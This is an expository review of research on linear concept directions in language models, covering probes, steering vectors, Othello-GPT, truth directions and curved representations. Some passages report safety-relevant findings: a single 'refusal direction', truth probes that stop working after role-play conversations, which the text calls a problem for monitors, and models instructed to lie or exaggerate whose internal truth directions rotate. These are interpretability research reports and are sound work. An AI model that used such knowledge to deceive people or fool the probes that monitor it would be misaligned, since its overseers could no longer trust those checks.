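Some concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite, so they have no word pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give each of these concepts a vector, which has a length as well as a direction. After whitening, the "animal" vector should have the same dot product with every animal word and zero with every other word. If the dot product were higher for "cat" than for "dog", pushing a representation towards "animal" would also favour "cat" over "dog". The vector's squared length is set equal to the shared dot product.

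For example, let the whitened rows for "dog", "robin" and "oak" be (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, √2). The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are then (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the vector for "animal" is (1, 0, 0). The "animal" and "mammal" vectors are 45 degrees apart, but the difference between them, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to "animal", and so is the difference between "bird" and "mammal". In the theory, these perpendicular differences are the orthogonality that encodes the hierarchy. Because of them, moving towards "animal" makes both kinds of animal more likely without favouring either.

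A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} is represented by the shape whose corners are the vectors for its three members. Park and colleagues prove that this shape is a simplex under natural conditions, which means only that its k corners span k − 1 dimensions. Unlike the corners of the simplex frame in neural collapse, they don't have to be equally spaced.

Researchers tested the theory on Google's Gemma-2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories from some of the words in that category, then projected other words onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and non-members 0. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the readout rows among the words.

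*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) extends the approach to languages. In Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen3, the representations of three languages from the same family form a triangle, and those of four form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are roughly orthogonal to the direction for the family. More similar languages lie closer together.

### Would random vectors pass?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that this geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated things each, and again found orthogonal differences and simplices. They found the same with real animal categories and a random, untrained readout.

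In the toy example, any grouping of the three rows produces a "hierarchy" because the rows are perpendicular. A made-up category called "blegg" could contain "dog" and "oak", with the average of their rows as its vector. This vector has a dot product of 1 with both words and 0 with "robin", and its squared length is 1. The difference between the "dog" and "blegg" vectors is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", as it was for "mammal" and "animal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this argument with six tokens, but it adds the tokens' vectors instead of averaging them. As a result, one of its three orthogonality relations fails that would hold if the vectors were averaged.

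Whitening can make all the rows perpendicular only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, so it can't do this for Gemma-2B, which has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. But most pairs are nearly perpendicular anyway, because the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 here. The simplices are also unsurprising, since a few random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form one.

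Lee and colleagues discuss the possible reply that real parent categories give a different result from random ones. If a random vector r replaced "animal", the dot product of (mammal − r) with r would be about −‖r‖², which is clearly not zero. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial, and the "blegg" example supports them, because a nonsense parent also passes as long as it contains the child's words.

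The result on held-out words is a better reply to this objection. A vector estimated from some members of a category can be used to identify the others only if the members have something in common, and perpendicularity doesn't help with that. This is why shuffling the rows destroyed the result. The objection therefore undermines orthogonality and simplices as evidence, but not the finding that real categories have shared vectors.

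In another control, Golechha and colleagues found that words for joy had projections centred on zero along the "sadness" vector. They argued that opposites should have negative projections, but Park and colleagues' theory predicts zero for every word that isn't about sadness, including words for joy. In that theory, the direction from sadness to joy is the difference between the vectors for the two concepts. The result therefore agrees with the theory, but supports it only weakly, because the theory predicts zero for opposites and unrelated words alike.

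Departures from orthogonality can be more informative. In LLaMA-2, the directions that weren't orthogonal formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten involving verbs, and random vectors wouldn't produce such blocks. The uneven distances between languages are better evidence than the tetrahedra for the same reason. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near each other to predict that earlier principal components should separate coarse categories and later ones should separate finer categories, and it finds this pattern in both word vectors and language models. Principal components don't depend on category labels, so there is no reason to expect a nonsense hierarchy to match them. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal.

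The linear representation hypothesis also does not require unrelated features to be orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that activations are weighted sums of feature directions, as Elhage and colleagues proposed. The second, linear accessibility, is that a linear probe can recover each feature's value. For accurate recovery, a feature's vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, but it can be strongly correlated with their vectors. In the four-word example, the steering vectors for gender and French, (1, −1) and (0, 1), are 135 degrees apart, yet each is perpendicular to the other concept's probe.

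Linear accessibility is the more demanding claim. If only k of the possible features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k when decoding can be nonlinear, and roughly as k² when it must be linear. In both cases, the number of possible features can be exponential in the number of dimensions.

### A claim that can fail

To make the hypothesis falsifiable, Lee and colleagues propose stating it for one feature at a time. The claim has to fix the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution of the data, a loss function and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

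average over x of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the representation of input x and y(x) is the feature's true value. For example, someone might claim that at layer 16 of a particular model, a linear probe can tell whether a sentence from a biography is about a man or a woman with an error of at most 5%. If the best linear probe has an error of 12%, the claim is false.

The claim that a network has put a feature into a linear form (a claim about formation) is separate from the claim that the rest of the network relies on that form (a claim about use). To test a claim about use, researchers have to specify an intervention on the representation and the change in output that should follow.

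The tolerance should be well below the error of the best constant guess. If 97% of the sentences are about men, a probe with W = 0 that always answers "man" has an error of 3%, so it satisfies the definition at any tolerance of 3% or more. The average error must also include examples the probe wasn't trained on, because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples. The result can also depend on how the feature is described. Probes on a model trained on the board game Othello were much better at telling "my" pieces from "yours" than black from white.

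### Which changes of coordinates matter?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* also requires a claim to specify which changes to the representation count as mere changes of coordinates, and to remain true under all of them. The table gives three common choices, each keeping everything listed in the rows above it.

| Changes that count as mere coordinates | What they leave unchanged |
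|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether two differences are parallel; whether a linear boundary can separate two groups |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Cosines between directions; effective rank |
| Rotation, reflection, plus a shift | Distances; the length of a steering vector |

Such changes affect a probe and a steering vector differently. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every representation in the four-word example. The steering vector (1, −1) is a displacement between representations, so it becomes (2, −1). The gender probe (1, 0) has to become (½, 0) to give the same readings as before. Their dot product is still 1, but the cosine between them rises from 0.71 to 0.89.

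Probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, even though software stores both as lists of d numbers. Researchers often compare them by cosine or use a probe's weights to steer, and both practices assume a particular inner product. The dispute over orthogonality is partly about which inner product to use.

Some parts of a network allow very general changes to their weights without any change in output. In standard attention, for example, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose has no effect on the output. Cosines between keys therefore describe one set of weights rather than the function the network computes. A researcher may reply that those weights are the ones people use. According to the paper, this is true, but generalising from the geometry requires evidence that it is stable across training runs.

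### Testing one concept

Suppose we want to know whether a middle layer of a language model represents gender linearly in English and French. We collect equal numbers of texts about men and women in both languages and train a linear probe on some of them. High accuracy on the held-out texts is evidence that the layer represents gender linearly, but the probe may have memorised which words go with which gender. We can check this with a control task, in which we give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 97% on gender and 95% on the arbitrary labels, we learn little from its accuracy about how the model represents gender. If it scores only 55% on the arbitrary labels, its accuracy on gender probably comes mostly from the representation.

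Next, we compare the linear probe with a nonlinear one. If both score 97%, nonlinearity adds nothing that we can detect. If the linear probe scores 75% and the nonlinear one 97%, the information is present but a linear probe can't fully read it. This could happen with a related feature, such as whether two people in a text have the same gender. If the representation contains only one direction for each person's gender, the four combinations form a parallelogram with the two "same" combinations at opposite corners, so no straight boundary can classify more than three corners correctly. Lee and colleagues also describe measures of how much training data or complexity a probe needs, which can distinguish features that are easy to read from those that are barely readable.

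High accuracy on mixed data doesn't show that English and French share a gender direction. For that, we need the parallelism score, with the two languages in place of the red and blue shapes. If u_en and u_fr are the gender directions measured in English and in French texts, the score is

α = (u_en·u_fr) / (‖u_en‖ ‖u_fr‖)

To interpret it, write g for half the sum of the two vectors and i for half their difference. The vector g is the part of the gender direction that the languages share, and i is the part that depends on the language. As Yang and colleagues show in an equivalent form, when u_en and u_fr have the same length,

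α = (‖g‖² − ‖i‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖i‖²)

A score of 0.6 means that 20% of the squared length comes from the language-dependent part. An invertible linear map, such as one that stretches the space, can change a score of 0.6 but not a score of 1.

Sampling noise also lowers the score. If the true directions are identical, with squared length Δ², and each group has n texts with a total variance of s² around their mean, the measured squared lengths are about Δ² + 2s²/n. The dot product is still Δ² on average, so the score is about Δ²/(Δ² + 2s²/n). If s² is 100 times Δ², the score is about 0.33 with 100 texts per group and 0.98 with 10,000. A low score from a small sample may therefore reflect noise. Comparing two halves of the English data with each other would show how much noise lowers the score.

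To test whether the shared direction is useful in practice, we can train the probe on English alone and apply it to French. The error estimate that Yang and colleagues derived for the coloured shapes becomes Φ(−α‖u_fr‖/2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the French texts along the probe and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes we move the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the French data. If we keep the English threshold, transfer can fail even with a score of 1. For example, suppose the male and female means are four standard deviations apart in both languages, but all the French representations are shifted four standard deviations towards "female". The English probe then misclassifies about 98% of the French texts about men.

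None of these measurements shows that the model uses the direction. To test this, we add an English steering vector to the representation of a French text that should continue with "roi", and see whether "reine" becomes more likely. This is a harder test than the one at the last layer, because the remaining layers process the change before it reaches the output. The language and capitalisation should stay the same, and a random vector of equal length should have less effect. A large vector might push the representation outside its normal range. We can reduce this risk by replacing only the component along the gender direction with the value from a matching text about a woman.

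A failed intervention doesn't refute the claim that a linear representation formed, because later layers may ignore a feature that a probe can read. Even a successful intervention may have changed only the next word. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being able to read and steer a relation from passing a stronger causal test, in which an edit must also have the right effects on related predictions. For example, if an edit really changed a monarch's gender from male to female in a French passage, the model should use "elle" for her in the next sentence.

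## Which features are directions, and which are not?

Researchers have found concept directions for board positions, truth, sentiment, place and many other features. For a few features, such as the days of the week, they have found circles or other curved shapes instead. Many of the directions change with the layer, the wording or the conversation.

### Othello and the wrong label

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict a legal next move from the moves so far, without giving it the board. A nonlinear probe could still recover the state of the board from the network's representations, but linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

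The problem was that those probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead used "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes were 62–75% accurate with the old labels and 99% with the new ones by the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies that rise from 90.8% in the first of eight layers to 99.5% in the last three.

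The choice of label matters because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it doesn't, and let s be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when ms = 1 and white when ms = −1. If the network has one direction for m and another for s, a linear probe can't separate black discs from white ones, for the same reason that it couldn't detect whether two people in a text had the same gender.

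This account roughly predicts the old probe's accuracy. After n moves the board holds 4 + n discs, which averages 34.5 over a 60-move game, so on average 46% of squares are empty. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would be right 73% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists the published linear probe's accuracy as 74%.

Garg's main concern is how much of a probe's accuracy the input alone could explain. The method computes a floor, which is the score of a predictor that sees only simple features of the input, and then the share of the remaining gap that the probe covers:

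(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. The floor predictor uses only which player placed each disc and ignores flips. With black and white labels, it gets 80% of squares right, so the linear probe's 74% isn't evidence of anything beyond disc placement. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor is 81%, and the linear probe covers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Othello-GPT therefore encodes flips in a form that a linear probe can decode.

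The network also uses these directions. When researchers added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the representations, Othello-GPT predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes follow-up work in which linear probes could also detect which discs a move flips. Linear board representations appeared even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

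A feature can therefore look nonlinear because researchers described it wrongly. But a defender of the linear representation hypothesis could keep redescribing any counterexample until it fits. In Othello, though, the new description not only made the feature linear but also gave researchers directions they could use to change the network's moves as expected.

### Facts by order of mention

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, reports a similar case in language models. Suppose we tell a model that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, and then ask what Bob eats. Zhou found a direction for "the second fact", whoever it was about, rather than a direction for Bob.

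Zhou measured how the representation at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second. For 64 new pairs of names, this change had an average cosine of 0.93 with the change measured on other lists in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the order of the facts nearly reversed the direction, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 in the same three models, respectively. In new lists of four facts, the order of mention explained 66%, 29% and 49% of the variance due to the question, while the position of the person's name in a fixed list of names explained none.

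The direction also works for steering, but better in some models than in others. Zhou added a vector such as "first fact to second fact" to the representation of a question about a new list. Qwen then gave the other fact's answer in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%, while random vectors of the same length almost never worked. Inserting the actual change in the model's representation when it is asked the other question worked in 92–97% of cases, so a shared vector captures most of the effect in Qwen but less than half in Llama.

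### Place, truth and the clues in the text

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of named places from Llama-2's activations. But an ending such as "-grad" or "-ville" narrows down a place's location before any model processes the name.

Garg's floor for this task is the R² achieved using only counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the place's name. It is 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States, and the published probes close 63–77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score of 1. For locations within New York City, the floor is 0.33, and the published probes score 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The evidence therefore supports a linear map of the world in Llama-2, but not a linear map of New York.

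Garg found even less support for probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama-2 chat model. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes. The model may well represent the attributes, but the probes' accuracy can't establish that it does.

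The evidence for a truth direction is stronger. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements separate along a direction, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. Garg's floor is 0.97–0.99 for statements comparing two numbers, because their wording gives away the answer. But when Garg trained the floor predictor on these statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same test. Shared wording can't explain that result, so it is good evidence for a truth direction that covers at least these two kinds of short factual statement.

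### Directions that change the output

Researchers have tested sentiment and refusal with interventions as well as probes. Lee and colleagues list studies that found a direction in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models for the sentiment of film reviews. In another study, adding a vector shifted text from negative to positive in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, OPT and Llama 3 8B. Arditi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse a request. In a 2025 study, researchers probed and steered refusal and five other behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

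A sparse autoencoder is a network that finds directions without labels, by learning to rebuild each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Templeton and colleagues applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security vulnerabilities in code, gender bias and deception. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model write about the bridge.

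Such results show that some directions affect the output, but they give little evidence about how many features are directions. A sparse autoencoder can only describe a representation as a sum of directions, so it would return directions even if the underlying structure were curved. If a model represented the days of the week as a circle, for example, the autoencoder might return seven features, one for each day.

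Some relations also lack a simple linear form. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map could turn the representation of a country into that of its capital, but researchers found no such map from companies to their chief executives. Companies and their chief executives are mentioned together less often in the training data than countries and their capitals.

### Circles and helices

In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. How much this weakens the strong version of the hypothesis depends on whether a feature may have more than one dimension.

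If day k is at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), with k running from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, a linear readout can identify every day. One such readout uses each day's point as that day's row. When the true day is k, it gives day j a score of cos(2π(j − k)/7), which is highest when j = k.

No single direction represents the day of the week, because the days lie on a circle. Even without noise, the best linear probe for the day's number has an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but their numbers differ by six. The step from Monday to Tuesday also points 51 degrees away from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday (a cosine of 0.62). To move any day forward by one, an intervention must therefore rotate the representation around the circle instead of adding a fixed vector.

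The circle refutes the claim that each feature has one direction, but not the broader claim that features lie in linear subspaces. Lee and colleagues propose a definition that allows a feature's value to be a vector. By that definition, the circle's two coordinates are linearly represented.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition on a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. If one turn of the helix covers ten numbers, then 23 and 33 have the same angle but different heights. A linear probe can read a number's size from its height along the axis, which is an ordinary direction, and its last digit from the two coordinates of the circle.

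A smooth curve may fit within a few dimensions. A linear probe can then recover the coordinates of each point, but the distance along the curve may be a nonlinear function of those coordinates.

### When more dimensions don't help

Gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector, provide a stronger counterexample. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that GRUs can use magnitude to store a token's position in the sequence. Tokens at different positions lie on concentric layers, like those of an onion.

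For example, suppose the vectors for four tokens point north, south, east and west. Each vector has length 2 when its token is in first position and length 1 when it is in second position. The eight points form two squares, one inside the other. No straight line separates the outer points from the inner ones, and the best line classifies six of the eight correctly. Squared length separates them, but it isn't a linear function of the coordinates.

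A linear probe still can't read the position when it has both coordinates, so this example refutes the strong version even if features can have several dimensions.

This result is compatible with the idea that a representation is a sum of directions with different strengths. Each token still has its own direction, and if we know the token, the strength along that direction gives its position. But no single direction encodes position for every token. The evidence comes from an architecture that transformers have largely replaced in language modelling, so we can't infer from it how common such codes are in current models.

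### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Even when researchers can find a direction for a behaviour, it may not control that behaviour reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model. Each prompt was a question with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Braun averaged the difference between the two answers' representations over 250 questions to get a steering vector, then tested the vector on 500 other questions.

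The vectors worked on average, but they made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That proportion ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and examples, and none was clearly better.

The geometry of the training examples partly predicted which steering vectors would work. Steering was more reliable when the difference between the two answers' representations pointed in a similar direction for each question, and when the representations of the two answers overlapped less along the steering vector. This makes sense because a fixed vector can't suit every question if the required changes differ. If the change needed for one question is more than 90 degrees from the steering vector, adding the vector moves the representation the wrong way.

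Braun concludes that a linear vector is too simple for many behaviours, but a good direction may exist that averaging the differences doesn't find. Deciding between these explanations would require new examples, because Braun tested a logistic regression on the same 1,000 representations used to fit it. The regression separated the two kinds of answer almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but in 4,096 dimensions it would have done so with almost any labels.

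### Truth in new words

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 4, the probes could separate true from false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

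Poulis and colleagues explain the reversal with two directions. True statements differ from false ones in the same way along the first direction, whether or not the sentence is negated. Along the second, the difference changes sign when the sentence is negated. At layer 7, the first direction accounts for about 10% of the variance related to truth and the second for about 38%. Each accounts for about 33% at layer 12, and the first dominates in later layers.

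These two directions correspond to the shared and context-dependent parts of the parallelism score. If we take the variance shares as their squared lengths, the score between affirmative and negative sentences is about (10 − 38)/(10 + 38), or −0.6, at layer 7 and about 0 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues show that the pair of directions at layer 12 is a stage between two others, whereas an earlier study had presented it as a general feature of how models represent truth.

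Probes can also fail on statements that are harder than the ones they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the same statements, even though the model has learned where the cities are. The longer lists also make the sentences longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the lower score.

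Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", the truth directions for simple facts were almost orthogonal to the directions found without it. Yet such instructions improved transfer between some tasks. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored 0.96 on simple facts with the instructions, but transferred weakly without them.

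Other studies also find that how well probes transfer depends on the type of change. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every model has a truth direction. According to Poulis and colleagues, its probes transfer well to simple logical variations of a statement and less well to exam and trivia questions. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of text collection broke truth probes, while a change of register, such as from formal to everyday language, mostly did not.

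When a probe fails to transfer, the direction may have moved or the information may have become harder to find. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities by training new probes after each change to the statements. They added typos, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Across ten models from four families, the new probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones as the statements became less like ordinary training text.

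In Llama 3.1 8B, nonlinear probes lost accuracy almost as fast as linear ones. The model's representations therefore contained less information about truth that either kind of probe could use, and a shift to another direction or a curved form can't fully explain the drop. Typos and machine translation may have caused some of this loss by obscuring what the statements meant.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

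A direction can also reverse while the question stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then inserted conversations before new questions and applied the same probe.

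In one conversation, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it made claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. After these conversations, the probe still classified answers to general questions correctly, but it classified non-factual answers to questions related to the conversation as factual.

Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe partly on examples in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers on purpose. The probe learned to classify these examples correctly but still failed after the longer conversations.

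The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories on similar topics had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that the direction doesn't measure a fixed belief.

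This is a serious problem for monitors, because a developer who checked the probe on general questions during the conversation would find that it still worked, even though it was wrong about the topic under discussion. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models may miss it. Steering along a direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

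### Directions that rotate between layers

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared a model told to be honest with the same model told to lie. In each condition, they measured the factuality direction, the difference between the mean representations of true and false statements. In the early-middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel. The angle between them began to grow at about layer 9, and in the later layers they were nearly opposite.

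Some reversal is unavoidable if the model follows the instruction. Suppose it has to answer "True" or "False", and let u be the readout row for "True" minus the row for "False". At the last layer, u·h must be positive for true statements and negative for false ones when the model answers honestly, and the reverse when it lies. The factuality direction must therefore have a positive component along u in the honest case and a negative one in the lying case.

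The directions are parallel in the earlier layers, where a probe can detect whether the statement is true even when the model is about to lie. The same pattern appeared when a model played a salesperson with a reason to exaggerate but was not instructed to lie. It also appeared for left and right when the model had to describe a scene from another person's position.

Yang, Chan and colleagues looked for a cause by copying the activity of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A few heads produced most of the change in the answers, and the rotation grew along with that change. They conclude that the lying and the rotation probably share a cause, but the experiment doesn't show that the rotation itself produces the lie.

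### Why do probes work best in the middle?

The main theories of concept directions cover only the last layer, yet probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes for place and time stop improving about halfway through the network. For sentiment, the effects peak in the middle layers and then decline. In the 2025 study of refusal and five other behaviours, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch between theory and experiment an open problem.

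One possible explanation is that the theory and the experiments often concern different kinds of concept. The theory covers contrasts between possible next words, such as "king" versus "queen". Many probes instead test for properties of the text the model has already read, such as toxicity. The last layer has to preserve such a property only if it affects next-token prediction.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, provide some evidence for this difference. In Gemma-2-2B, they traced which sparse features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then removed the features unique to each group, one group at a time. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any generated tokens. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed every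 generated token but left the score at 101.8.

The separation was less clear for truth. Removing the probe's features lowered the truth score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the truth score. So a model may use largely separate features to detect a concept and to choose the next token, but this depends on the concept and the model.

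Zhou's experiments fit the same explanation. The shared directions for "first fact" and "second fact" work in the late-middle layers, while later representations contain the answer itself. Once the model has found the pear, it no longer needs to represent that the pear was in the second fact.

Some concepts, however, are clearest in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the toxicity score rose most sharply at layer 22 of 26, compared with layer 14 for truth. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for arithmetic also became accurate at much later layers than those for simple facts. A model can't represent the result of a calculation before doing it, so the tendency for concepts to be clearest in the middle layers may reflect which concepts researchers have most often studied.

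This explanation also does not account for why most of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer, as Lee and colleagues report. Researchers could use gender to test whether late layers keep only what the next prediction needs, because gender can be a property of both the text so far and the next word. In a passage about a woman, they could compare places where the next word is "she" with places where it is "the". If late layers keep only what the prediction needs, a gender probe on those layers should stay accurate before "she" and become less accurate before "the".

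## Why would training turn a concept into a direction?

A language model's loss function rewards accurate next-token probabilities and has no term that favours parallel directions. Several theories explain why concept directions form anyway. Most describe the representations at the end of training. One also predicts that the parallelism score can rise, peak and fall during training.

### Matching ratios

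The oldest explanations are about word vectors and use counts of which words appear near each other. Suppose training makes the dot product of two word vectors equal to their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. For any neighbouring word c, it follows that

(v_queen − v_king)·v_c = log [p(c | queen) / p(c | king)]

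Suppose "dress" is three times as common near "queen" as near "king", and also three times as common near "woman" as near "man". If the two ratios match for every nearby word, then the vector differences "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" have the same dot product with every nearby word's vector. If those words' vectors span the space, the two differences are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues based an account of word analogies on this kind of matching.

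*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) extends the argument to next-token prediction. In the paper's model, each token stands for a yes or no on every concept, while each context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. The difference between the readout rows for "queen" and "king" again measures the log odds between the two words.

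If these odds are the same for every male–female pair and in every context that leaves gender open, the row differences all have the same dot product with the representations of those contexts. The differences are therefore identical within the space that those representations span. The odds would be the same if the concepts were statistically independent, but that is a strong assumption about real text. For example, if "king" is five times as common as "queen" where gender is open, "man" would also have to be five times as common as "woman" there.

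### A hidden classification problem

Jiang and colleagues also show that gradient descent can align the differences when the odds don't match. The important contexts are those that settle the concept. Let h_f be the representation of a context that requires a female word and h_m that of one that requires a male word. If Δ is the row for "queen" minus the row for "king", this part of training minimises

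exp(−Δ·h_f) + exp(Δ·h_m)

The loss keeps falling as Δ gets longer, so Δ grows without limit. Its direction approaches the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on h_f and h_m, so the difference between "woman" and "man" approaches the same direction.

For example, let h_f be (1, 0) and h_m be (0, 1), and hold both fixed. The direction with the widest margin is (1, −1). Suppose the "queen" difference starts at (0.3, 0.8) and the "woman" difference at (−0.5, 0.1), with a cosine of −0.16 between them. If we follow gradient descent in very small steps for 10 units of time, the differences reach (2.43, −2.35) and (2.36, −2.39), and their cosine is above 0.999.

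The differences align much more slowly if they also have parts outside the plane of the two contexts. Training doesn't change those parts, and they matter less only because the parts in the plane keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of time. If each difference starts with an outside part of length 3, and the two outside parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the differences is 0.56 at time 10 and 0.98 at time 1,000,000. A cosine below 1 in a trained model is therefore compatible with a theory in which the cosine approaches 1.

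Jiang and colleagues prove that when training updates the contexts too, and starts from perpendicular vectors of equal length, the difference between the two contexts also lines up with the row differences. The same vector can then be used both to measure the concept and to steer it.

In simulations of the full model with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies and probabilities, the average cosine between row differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. In LLaMA-2, the average change in representation between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was more similar to the row differences for related concepts than to those for unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

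The theorem covers a favourable part of the problem, in which each context specifies one concept and leaves all the others open. Every word pair therefore trains on the same two contexts, so royal words can't acquire a gender direction of their own. In Jiang and colleagues' example with three concepts, if the training contexts always specify the first two together, the direction for the second can depend on the value of the first. Jiang and colleagues also let training set each context's vector freely, as the unconstrained features model does for photographs. Like Park and colleagues' theory, their proofs cover only the last layer.

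### Directions inherited from the input

In *Spectral Principal Paths*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that covers the middle layers. They propose that the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, already contain concept directions, and that later layers preserve these directions. They trace a direction by taking pairs of texts that differ in one concept and finding the main axis of the differences between their representations at each layer.

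They prove that this axis turns only slightly from one layer to the next if it clearly dominates the other axes and if the surrounding text affects different pairs in unrelated ways. But 32 turns of 3 degrees add up to 96 degrees if they all go the same way, and to only about 17 degrees if they are unrelated. Tian and colleagues report stable axes in four language models with 7 to 30 billion parameters.

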